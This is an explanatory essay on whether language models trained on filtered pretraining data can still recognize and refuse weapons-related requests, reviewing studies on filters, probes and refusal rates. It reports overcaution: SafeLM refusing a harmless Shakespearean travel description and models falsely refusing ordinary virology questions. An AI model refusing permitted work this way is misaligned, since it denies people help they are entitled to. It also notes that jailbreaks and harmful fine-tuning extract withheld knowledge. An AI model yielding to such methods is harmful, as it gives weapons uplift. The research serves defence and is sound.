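# Can a language model recognize weapons requests from general knowledge alone?

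## The objection, the reply and the two kinds of knowledge

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen text from a corpus before a developer first trains a language model on it. A model that never reads the technical literature on dangerous pathogens, nerve agents or software exploits should be less useful to someone who wants to misuse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters of this kind among its priorities for biological and chemical security. Critics raise the ignorance objection, arguing that a model that is ignorant of a hazard cannot tell when someone is asking about it, and so cannot refuse the request. Defenders of filtering reply that recognizing such a request takes only general knowledge, roughly what a newspaper reader has, so developers can still remove the protocols and enhancement details.

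### Where knowledge and refusal come from

A developer trains a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. No one picks which facts it should learn, and a model that predicts chemistry articles well has absorbed much of the chemistry in them, including the dangerous parts. In post-training, which uses far less text, the developer then gives the model examples of wanted behavior, including hazardous requests paired with refusals. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly describe pretraining as giving a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as drawing them out in a form that people can use.

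The division is not absolute. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that models refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries before any post-training, perhaps because web text contains many examples of people refusing requests. But these rates are too low to rely on, so the models still need post-training.

Refusal training doesn't remove the underlying knowledge from a model. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of safety training across six scientific domains, found that most harmless responses came from models that apparently knew the answer and declined to give it, while a few came from ignorance. This is a fragile safeguard for weapons, because a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the training) or further fine-tuning can still elicit the answer. Filtering training data limits what the model learns, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it the most intuitive way to prevent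 a capability.

The forget domain is the subject a developer wants to remove from a model's knowledge, and the retain domains are the subjects that should stay intact. Document filtering removes every document that a word list or classifier flags. Token filtering removes only the flagged words or word pieces within a document, or keeps the model from training on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used document filtering on models of 6.9 billion parameters and measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted attempts to reteach the missing subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data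 Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

Filtering does not directly affect refusal, because the developer can still post-train a filtered model on examples of refusals. But that training has less knowledge to build on and, according to the ignorance objection, too little remains.

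### The objection

Jeff Wu set out an early version in *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post on how to train an anti-racist language model. A developer could delete racist documents from the corpus and hope that the model never learns to write such things. But if a user asks for an essay defending a racist thesis, the model may still manage it by drawing on the essays and half-similar statements in the rest of the corpus. Alternatively, the developer could keep the racist text, treat pretraining as "learning knowledge", and add a phase of "learning behavior" that trains the model to argue against the thesis when a user asks for such an essay. Wu admits that this plan looks harder because it takes human labor and difficult decisions about what the model should say, but he thinks filtering only dodges those decisions. In an analogy he calls very imperfect, he says that parents who want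 an anti-racist kid should teach the child about racism and then how to combat it, rather than shelter the child from it.

He also predicts that filtering will work less well as models get better at generalizing, because a model will be able to infer the intent behind a racist essay even if its pretraining data contained no similar intents. He expects fine-tuning to work better, because models will need fewer examples to learn the values their developers want.

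Wu objects that a filtered model could still comply with a racist request, and that nobody has taught it to do otherwise. He doesn't say it would fail to recognize the request. That claim comes from later readers. Rathi and Radford cite his post for the worry that a model may have to know the undesired material to respond to it properly, for example by refusing.

Racist essays are also an imperfect comparison for weapons. A model that writes fluent essays can probably write a racist one, but fluency alone isn't enough to produce a working laboratory protocol. O'Brien and colleagues similarly speculate that a model may need to "understand" harm to resist propensities such as toxicity, but that the same does not hold for precise facts that come from a small share of the corpus. They skipped instruction tuning, so their experiments did not test refusal. Wu's forecast even slightly supports the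 other side, because a model that can infer the intent behind an essay unlike any it has read should have some chance of inferring the intent behind a request.

A stronger version of the objection concerns dual-use science, where the same facts serve vaccine research and weapons. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses more precisely the better it has learned the answers it must withhold, since hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They mark hazardous sentences with a special token during continued pretraining, then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them otherwise. The provider never gives users the marker. In free-text answering, a comparison model trained on the refusals without the answers refused 48.2% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 30.1% for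 the model that had also learned the answers. They then varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training material from 30% to 100%. Over 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

This result supports a narrower claim than the ignorance objection. The refusals-only model caught more of the hazardous questions than its rival did, 94.7% against 87.9%. Its weakness was false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), with no sign of extra missed requests (hazardous requests that a model does not recognize as hazardous). These models also weren't ignorant in the way a filtered model is. They all started from a released model that already answered 79% of WMDP-Bio correctly, and the less knowledgeable runs had trained on wrong answers, which may blur the boundary between hazardous and harmless requests in ways that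 simply lacking the knowledge does not.

### The reply in three premises

The reply can accept most of Wu's analogy. A child does have to learn what racism is, and can learn it without a shelf of racist pamphlets. Applied to weapons, and in its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. To refuse a hazardous request, a model must recognize it as hazardous.
2. Recognizing it takes only concept-level knowledge: what the hazard is, what kind of thing it belongs to, what it does and why it is dangerous.
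3. Filters can remove operational knowledge (how to make, enhance, acquire or use the hazard, with the protocols, parameters and fixes for failures) and leave concept-level knowledge in place.

A model can therefore refuse a weapons request without knowing the operational detail, but a filtered model won't necessarily refuse, because recognition alone does not produce refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three models overwhelmingly complied with harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations, could still separate 300 harmful cybersecurity requests from 300 benign ones. It scored above 0.97 in the late layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones, but this no longer led to refusal. Post-training therefore has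 to teach a model to refuse the harmful requests it recognizes, with or without a filter.

Critics and defenders both tend to grant premise 1, though it may be too strict. A model could learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar without judging anything dangerous, and Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered models did something close to this. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which holds only where general knowledge is enough to recognize what makes a request hazardous. Premise 3 is a claim about engineering and could fail even if the other two were true. For example, the stronger filter that O'Brien and colleagues built drops documents based on a word list with entries like "pathogen", which can catch an encyclopedia article as easily as a protocol.

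### From name to working detail

Concept-level and operational knowledge are the two ends of a scale, and most of what people know about a subject falls between them. Two harmless subjects illustrate the steps along the scale.

| Step | Sourdough bread | A pin tumbler door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Sourdough" is something people bake | "Pin tumbler" is something found on doors |
| Category | A bread raised without packaged yeast | A mechanical lock that opens with a key |
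| Effect | The loaf rises and tastes sour | The door stays shut without the right key |
| General mechanism | Wild yeast and bacteria ferment the flour, and the dough traps the gas | The key lifts small pins to the one height at which the cylinder turns |
| Method | Feed a starter, mix, let the dough rise, shape it, bake | Take out the cylinder, replace the worn pins, put it back |
| Working detail | How much water this flour needs, how long to wait in a cold kitchen, why the loaf spread flat | Which pin lengths this maker uses, what to do when a spring jams |

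Someone who has eaten sourdough but never baked it has the first three steps and perhaps the fourth. They can tell that "why did my loaf spread flat?" is a question about baking without knowing the answer. In the reply to the ignorance objection, the model would likewise recognize questions about weapons without knowing the answers.

The general mechanism is the difficult step, because knowing why something is dangerous usually means knowing a little about how it works, and that can hint at a method. For example, someone who knows that dough rises because living yeast fills it with trapped gas can guess that leaving the dough somewhere warm for a while will help.

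At least one developer, OpenAI, has published a policy that draws the line at about this point. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) commits the company to refusing explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests, such as questions about virology experiments or genetic engineering, its default for the general public is to offer "high-level insights that support expert understanding" and to hold back enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. It identifies step-by-step instructions and wet-lab troubleshooting as the risky material. Lee and colleagues used a similar boundary when they asked AI judges to flag answers as actionable if they contained procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or agent-specific detail. Both rules apply to what a model says, whereas a filter has to draw its line in the training text. The models covered by OpenAI's rule may well have learned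 the detail they withhold.

Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Information Hazards* (2011), long before language models made it practical. A data hazard is specific data that creates risk if it spreads, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk "even without a data-rich detailed specification", such as the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Data hazards are at the operational end of the scale, while idea hazards are higher up, around the general mechanism. Concept-level knowledge can still be dangerous, because Bostrom writes that the idea may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs to work out the details.

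This is compatible with the reply, which requires only that leaving general ideas in a model adds little uplift, meaning help beyond what the person could do without the model. A person skilled enough to build on a bare idea has probably met it already. A harder problem is that the prepared developer might be the model itself. If Wu is right that models will generalize further and further from what they have read, a capable enough model might work out a method from the general mechanism. Removing the operational text would then achieve less than premise 3 implies.

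### Three things "recognize" can mean

Premises 1 and 2 both depend on the word "recognize", which can mean naming the subject of a request, judging that the request is dangerous, or explaining why.

Identifying a question's subject is the easiest task. Someone who knows the first few steps of the scale can usually tell that a question is about bread or nerve agents, though they may not recognize one phrased entirely in working detail. But knowing the subject is little help in judging whether the question is dangerous. In an account of its nuclear safeguards, the AI developer Anthropic describes flagged conversations that turned out to be harmless discussion of current events, which became clear when a further step reviewed several flagged conversations together. Recognizing them as harmless took context, which more knowledge of nuclear physics would not have supplied.

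Judging whether a request is dangerous depends on what the person wants to do, and the wording often shows that. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which anyone can tell apart without knowing how a gun works. Sometimes the wording isn't enough. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a safety-trained model infers a user's legitimacy entirely from what the user supplies, so a vaccine researcher and an impostor can send the same words. Operational knowledge would not help the model distinguish them. It matters more for judging how much a given answer would contribute to harm, which is difficult for people too. OpenAI notes that most expert red teamers, whom it pays to break its safeguards, lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge how harmful an output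 is. Even so, red teamers have an answer to assess, while a model deciding whether to refuse has only the request.

Learning to explain why a request is dangerous affects a model's judgment. Kim and Kim split the responses used in safety training into a stock refusal statement and a rationale for the refusal. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals at a comparable level of safety, while the stock statements pushed models toward superficial cues in the wording. For a weapon, the rationale can be general, such as that a disease spreads easily and kills many of the people who catch it. It probably should stay general even in a model that knows more, because a refusal that specified exactly which step made a request dangerous would create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This is the risk that comes from pointing an adversary toward an especially potent idea or piece of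 data, even one already in print.

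## Why recognizing can take less knowledge than producing

Premise 2 of the reply, that concept-level knowledge is enough to recognize a hazardous request, sounds plausible partly because recognizing looks like a much smaller task than producing. A model that recognizes a request has answered one yes-or-no question, which a blind guesser would get right half the time. To produce a working procedure, the model has to get every step right. If the procedure involves twenty choices with eight options each, a blind guesser has about one chance in a billion billion of getting them all right.

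That comparison doesn't prove much, because a short answer can still be hard to find. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is also a yes-or-no question, and strong players get it wrong. Premise 2 requires the more specific claim that someone who already has concept-level knowledge would judge requests no better after learning the operational details. Information theory gives an exact way to state this.

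### The sufficiency condition

Let Y be 1 if a request drawn at random from all those a model receives is hazardous, and 0 if it is not. Let C be everything that concept-level knowledge reveals about the request, such as its subject, the purpose its wording suggests and how dangerous things of that kind are. Let O be what operational knowledge adds, for instance that an ordinary-sounding step has little use outside a weapons program.

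Concept-level knowledge suffices exactly when O gives no further information about Y to someone who has C. In other words, the probability that a request is hazardous is the same given C and O as it is given C alone, whatever the request. Where this fails, the size of the shortfall is

I(Y;O|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,O)

The vertical bar means "given", and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Y|C) is how uncertain someone with concept-level knowledge remains, on average, about whether a request is hazardous. H(Y|C,O) is the same quantity for someone who also has operational knowledge. The difference, I(Y;O|C), is the conditional mutual information of Y and O given C. It can't be negative, and it is zero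 exactly when concept-level knowledge suffices.

Only this difference supports the ignorance objection. H(Y|C,O) may be large, as when a vaccine researcher and an impostor send the same words, but by definition more laboratory knowledge would not reduce it. The shortfall is an average over the requests a model gets, so the same model could have a negligible shortfall as a homework helper and a serious one as an assistant in a virology lab.

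### When to refuse

A model has to answer or refuse without being certain. Suppose that a false refusal costs F and a missed request costs M, in any unit that lets the developer compare the two. If a request is hazardous with probability p, refusing it costs (1 − p)F on average, because the refusal is a mistake whenever the request was harmless. Answering it costs pM on average. Refusing is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to

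p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should refuse any request that is more likely than not to be hazardous. If missing a hazardous request is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold for refusing falls to a 10% chance of hazard. The harm from a missed request depends on how much help the model can give, so a filter can change the threshold as well as the model's knowledge.

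The rule makes premise 2 easier to satisfy in practice than the sufficiency condition suggests, because operational knowledge improves decisions only when it moves a request across the threshold. Suppose a model estimates from general knowledge that a request is 30% likely to be hazardous, and operational knowledge would give it a more accurate estimate of 45%. If its threshold is 10%, it refuses the request either way.

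### An invented example

Suppose a model with concept-level knowledge sorts 1,000 requests into three groups by how they look, and that M = 9F. All the numbers are invented, and real traffic presumably contains far fewer hazardous requests.

| How the requests look | Number | Share hazardous | Cheaper action | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 800 | 1% | Answer | 8 missed requests | 72F |
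| Hazardous | 100 | 95% | Refuse | 5 false refusals | 5F |
| Unclear | 100 | 30% | Refuse | 70 false refusals | 70F |
| All | 1,000 | 13.3% | | 83 errors | 147F |

Of the 100 unclear requests, 30 are hazardous, which is well above the 10% threshold, so the model refuses them all. Refusing the 70 harmless ones causes a loss of 70F, compared with 270F for answering the 30 hazardous ones.

If the model also had operational knowledge that sorted the unclear group perfectly and made no difference to the rest, the total loss would fall by 70F to 77F. The unclear group has an entropy of 0.88 bits per request and makes up a tenth of the traffic, so the information that operational knowledge adds, I(Y;O|C), is about 0.09 bits per request. Concept-level knowledge reduces uncertainty considerably more in this example, from 0.57 bits per request to 0.18, by sorting the requests into three groups.

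In this example, lacking operational knowledge adds false refusals, but the model misses the same eight requests either way. The refusals-only model that Lee and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern. Ignorance would add misses if a miss were treated as not much worse than a false refusal. At M = 2F, the threshold for refusing is one in three, so the model answers the unclear group, including its 30 hazardous requests. It would be odd to treat helping with a weapon as only twice as bad as a false refusal, at least for a model that could help a lot.

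If M exceeds 99F, the threshold drops below 1% and the model should refuse even the 800 requests that look harmless, which would make it useless. A developer who considers missed requests that harmful needs a model that can use general knowledge to recognize most requests as harmless with far more than 99% confidence.

The 70F is also the maximum benefit of operational knowledge for refusal in this example. A developer deciding whether to filter out that knowledge would weigh this benefit against the harm the knowledge does when someone extracts it with a jailbreak.

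### Small classifiers

The sufficiency condition assumes a reader who extracts all the information in C. A real network might need a great deal of stored knowledge to come close to that. The classifiers that developers use to choose which text to filter provide a partial test, because they recognize dangerous or off-limits text even though they are often very small.

O'Brien and colleagues tuned ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter model built to analyze text rather than write it, on 198,184 documents to flag text related to biological threats. The language models whose training data they filtered are about seventeen times larger. Tuning the classifier took roughly a five-thousandth of the computation used to train one of those models, not counting ModernBERT's own pretraining. The classifier reviewed documents that a word list had caught and readmitted those it judged harmless. The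 language model averaged 30.5% on two versions of WMDP-Bio when the classifier was used, compared with 29.9% when the word list alone decided and 39.7% with no filter. The classifier therefore seems to have readmitted little text that helps a model on this test.

The word list, an even simpler recognizer, has 6,178 terms and flags any document that contains at least two of them. In a test on labeled documents, it caught 98% of those related to biological threats, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were related. When the researchers added ordinary web pages to the test, that share fell to 44%. Spotting the general subject takes no understanding, but ruling out harmless documents that use the same vocabulary is harder.

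Rathi and Radford gave their classifiers a finer task, labeling each token in a text as medical or non-medical, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They left the underlying models unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to their activations. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) with recall (the share of medical tokens the probe flags) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

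On the test set, ModernBERT-Large reached 0.812. A model of 65 million parameters that Rathi and Radford trained on educational web pages did slightly better, at 0.834. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, reached 0.880, though together they have less than a third of ModernBERT-Large's parameters. They read in both directions because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security depending on what surrounds it. The largest version, labeled 224M, reached 0.894. That label seems to give the size of each model in the pair, which would make the final classifier slightly larger than ModernBERT-Large.

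They also trained the 61M pair on much more medical text, drawing half of its pretraining data from the biomedical archive PubMed. F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on the validation set and fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the test set. Ordinary educational pages apparently contain enough medicine for a model to learn to recognize the subject, and adding thousands of research papers helps very little. This is probably the most encouraging detail for premise 2, although it concerns recognizing a subject rather than a hazard.

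Chen and colleagues came closer to hazard itself. They compared six ways of flagging text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Method | How it flags a document | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, applies a written set of rules | 0.96 |
| Prompted classifier, second version | The same model applies rules about another aspect of these weapons | Lower |
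| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model applies what it learned from labeled examples | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | A model specialized in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Lower |
| FastText | A very cheap model weighs words and word pairs, with weights learned from labeled examples | Lower |
| Named-entity match | A program measures how densely the document mentions listed names | No score |

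The small fine-tuned model nearly matched the large one. Holdout loss is the method closest to the ignorance objection, because it recognizes harmful text by how familiar a model is with that kind of text. It performed worse than the two best methods, even though it also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a difference in prediction error is a crude way to use knowledge, so this result is weak evidence that the knowledge itself is unhelpful.

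The test was also easy. The harmful documents were a model's answers to questions from WMDP, the test family that includes WMDP-Bio, and the harmless ones were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The ranking did not hold on real pretraining text. Adding the prompted classifier to the fine-tuned one as a second step produced a filter that slightly raised the language model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet surely knew more science than the small model, but it lacked labeled examples showing the line between harmful and harmless text.

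### What the classifiers had read

But labeled examples are themselves text from the domain. More than 67,000 of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to tune ModernBERT were about the knowledge they wanted to remove. Most of these were research papers, or rewrites of research papers as lectures, exams and articles. A large language model also picked the terms for the word list from 15,231 such papers. Rathi and Radford fitted their probes on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. These classifiers show that recognition needs little capacity, but they don't show that a model can learn it without exposure to the domain. A model trained on filtered data has plenty of capacity but has had little of this exposure.

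A developer can easily restore some of the exposure. Post-training on hazardous requests paired with refusals shows a model what such requests look like without giving it the answers. The developer can also put a separate classifier in front of the filtered model. A classifier trained on the dangerous papers is much less risky than a chatbot trained on them, because it cannot generate text. Neither measure proves premise 2, since both supply examples that general training text would not, but they reduce the harm if the premise is slightly wrong.

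Requests can also be harder to recognize than documents. A research paper contains thousands of words of evidence about its subject, while a request may be a single sentence. The same 224M model that scored 0.894 on tokens scored 0.941 on whole documents, which fits the idea that more text makes recognition easier, although the labels for the two tasks came from different sources. Someone making a request can also choose words that conceal its purpose, which researchers seldom have reason to do in a paper.

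### Refusal before chat training

Base models, which have only been pretrained, already refuse some harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models and counted replies that opened with phrases like "I cannot" as refusals. On average, the models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of a set of harmless ones. The chat versions of the same models refused 90% and 3%, so chat training made refusals of harmful requests much more frequent but left the rate for harmless requests the same.

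Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in their pretraining text, since both appeared after its release. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages collected before then, and it also refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals differed from the others', though. They tended to be short and blunt, and when the researchers strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal, the model often answered that it did not understand the request or could not do it. A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, which also has older training data, refused 13% of requests and often produced nonsense.

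Another commenter's explanation is that assistants in ordinary text often refuse harmful instructions, so a model that continues a dialogue with an "assistant" predicts a refusal. Someone replies that a "henchman" would probably have fewer scruples. On this account, the model doesn't need values of its own, but it still has to distinguish harmful instructions from others, which it learned to do from general text.

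The base models in *SafeEvo*, a later paper, also refused some harmful queries. *SafeEvo* searched each model for a small group of neurons that could produce refusals without the others, and found that less than 1% of the neurons searched was enough. The models refused every harmful query in the test when only that group was active, and none when only that group was switched off. A model that refused every request would also score 100% on harmful queries, so this result is more about how models produce refusals than about whether they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

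Developers can also deliberately train a base model to refuse. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding safety reflections to pretraining cut the success rate of one set of attacks on a base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a variant of the method. A base model's refusals may therefore come from safety data its developer added, and they don't necessarily reflect good judgment. For example, *Beyond Safe Data* describes SafeLM, an earlier model with safety data in its pretraining, declining to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because this would be inappropriate.

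Linear probes can test whether a model recognizes harmful requests without relying on whether it refuses them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models using 450 prompts from XSTest. This test set pairs harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful questions that use the same words. On prompt types they had not seen, the probes scored between 0.88 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. The best classifier using only the prompts' wording scored 0.73. Pretraining had evidently given these models a way to tell many harmful requests from harmless ones, which the probes could find with a few hundred examples.

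The advantage shrank on a second collection, OR-Bench, where the same probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, against 0.64 for the wording alone. They flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were benign, compared with at most 3% of everyday instructions. As Tsatsos summarizes it, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that its probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that simple word counts did equally well. Base models therefore seem to detect how harmful a request sounds, and only partly how harmful it is. Both of Tsatsos's collections cover harmful requests in general, so the figures for weapons science could be better or worse.

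The probes' scores were also not comparable between the two collections. A cutoff that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The refusal rule compares a probability with F / (F + M), and a score that shifts this much between collections is not yet a probability. To apply the rule, a developer would have to recalibrate the score on requests like those the model receives.

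## What filtering removes and what it leaves

Base models learn from general text to detect many harmful requests, so a filter that deletes too much general text could weaken that ability. Premise 3 of the reply is that a filter can avoid this by removing operational knowledge and sparing concepts. The evidence for this premise is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford all measured their filtered models' knowledge of the forget domain and neighboring domains, but none scored concept-level and operational knowledge separately.

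### How one filter chose its documents

O'Brien and colleagues started from 24,453 research papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected as examples of the knowledge to remove. To build the word list, they had the language model Llama 3.3 70B go through most of these papers and extract scientific terms that would be rare in general text. The model then checked each term individually and kept those that pointed to biological risk even in isolation. Finally, the researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, leaving only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the labeled papers coming from the hazardous set.

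That rule still admits terms that occur mostly in ordinary biology. A random sample of 100 entries includes "memory b cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", any of which could appear in a newspaper.

The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on a final 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science. The strong filter deleted every document that contained two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42% of first-stage documents, or about 35 million. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to the ModernBERT classifier, which reduced the share deleted there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

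The classifier split long documents into chunks and applied a strict threshold, rejecting a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, and with the classifier reviewing both stages, the same design deleted only 0.94% of the first-stage documents. The amount of general text such a filter removes therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which the developer can change.

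The two-term rule is also more likely to remove long explanations than brief mentions. A news report that a terrorist group once tried to weaponize a disease may contain one listed term or none, in which case it stays. An encyclopedia article on how the disease spreads will easily contain two. The filter therefore probably keeps more of the information about names, categories and effects than about general mechanisms.

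### What it deleted

O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few randomly chosen deletions from each source of text. Most of the documents deleted from the final stage were academic papers, commonly in biomedicine, public health and virology. The samples also include three other documents that the classifier reviewed and rejected: a news item about oil prices during a wave of Covid, a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a forum question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

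These mistakes waste data but barely weaken premise 3, since a model learns nothing about weapons from basketball articles. A more important deletion was a summarization exercise built around a popular-science article on the deadliest viruses. The article ranks them by how often they kill the people they infect, how many people they have killed and whether the threat is growing. This is a clear example of concept-level knowledge, and the part of the article shown contains no protocols. Losing one such article makes little difference because the web has thousands like it, but the same rule would probably delete many of those too, since they use much the same vocabulary.

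The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates and say they deliberately erred on the side of deleting too much. To get training labels for the classifier, they had Llama 3.3 70B sort web documents, with instructions to flag anything borderline and to lean toward flagging technical text about Covid. They expect ordinary engineering to make the filters more precise. Their samples show that a filter of this kind removes some concept-level text, but not how much a model can still learn from the nine-tenths of documents that remain.

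### What the scores measure

WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each, and a model can answer many of them without any knowledge of biology. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they gave three other language models the options without the questions and removed the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly. For the second, they present each answer separately, measure the probability the model assigns to it, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

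| Filter | First-stage documents deleted | Final-stage documents deleted | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The last column is MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The strong filter removed the model's whole advantage over guessing when the options were hidden and about two-fifths of it when they were shown.

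Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same.

The filtered models still beat guessing when they are given the answer options, and the reason is less clear. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Another possibility is that some knowledge of general concepts survived the filtering. Someone who knows roughly what viruses do can rule out a silly answer without knowing the right one.

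The total score can't settle this because WMDP-Bio tests both kinds of knowledge. One of its six topics is bioweapons and bioterrorism, and a sample question on that topic asks what general attributes would make an agent effective for a terrorist. Another question in the test asks why investigators struggle to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. A well-read journalist could answer both, but would have to guess on questions from other topics about laboratory techniques for modifying viruses.

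Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 20 concept questions and 80 operational ones. Two filtered models could get the same total in opposite ways:

| Model | Concept questions correct | Operational questions correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts spared | 15 of 20 (75%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 35% |
| Concepts lost | 5 of 20 (25%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 35% |

If premise 3 holds, filtering produces the first model. The second is the worst outcome for a developer because it has lost the knowledge that would help it refuse and kept some of the knowledge it should withhold. With the options shown, both score about the same as the strongly filtered model did.

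A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives another reason for caution about WMDP-Bio scores. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, in one version by filling them with high-school cell biology. They hoped training on the rewrites would make their filtered model's lack of hazardous knowledge more robust, but its WMDP-Bio scores often rose. They suspect the biology-flavored text helped the model exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, a model's WMDP-Bio score can rise without the model learning anything a weapon maker could use.

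The tests of what the filter preserved have a similar gap. The researchers used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to represent harmless biology that a model should keep, and left out its virology questions because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. They report that filtering had only minor effects on general capabilities, in which they include school biology. But school biology covers topics such as cells, inheritance and ecosystems, so a model can answer every question correctly without any knowledge of biological weapons.

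Chen and colleagues' results have the same limits. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the model's advantage over guessing by 33%, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

That advantage was small to begin with. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. The same calculation for the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues, with the options shown, gives a drop from 24% to 14%. By this measure, some knowledge remained after either filter, though part of what remained may be shortcuts or harmless concepts.

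At the threshold they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or school-level chemistry and biology. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology. The result at the chosen threshold is encouraging for the retain domains closest to weapons, but it provides little evidence about whether the model still knows what a nerve agent is.

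Chen and colleagues added a named-entity match to the fine-tuned classifier, but this didn't consistently improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A developer who wants a model to recognize hazardous names therefore has little reason to filter by name as well. However, Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier may already have caught most of the documents containing those names, in which case the model might not recognize them even without the name filter.

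### Testing concepts directly

A better test would cover the same set of hazards at every level of detail, from their names to operational specifics. The concept questions could cover which of four substances is a nerve agent, or why health officials worry more about a disease that spreads before people feel ill. The operational questions could come from the technical part of WMDP-Bio, which uses harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model should score well above chance at every level, because a score already near chance can't fall much further. If premise 3 is right, filtering should leave the concept scores about the same and bring the operational scores down to chance.

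The same models should then sort a set of requests into hazardous and harmless, because knowing what a nerve agent is matters here only if it helps them tell the two apart.

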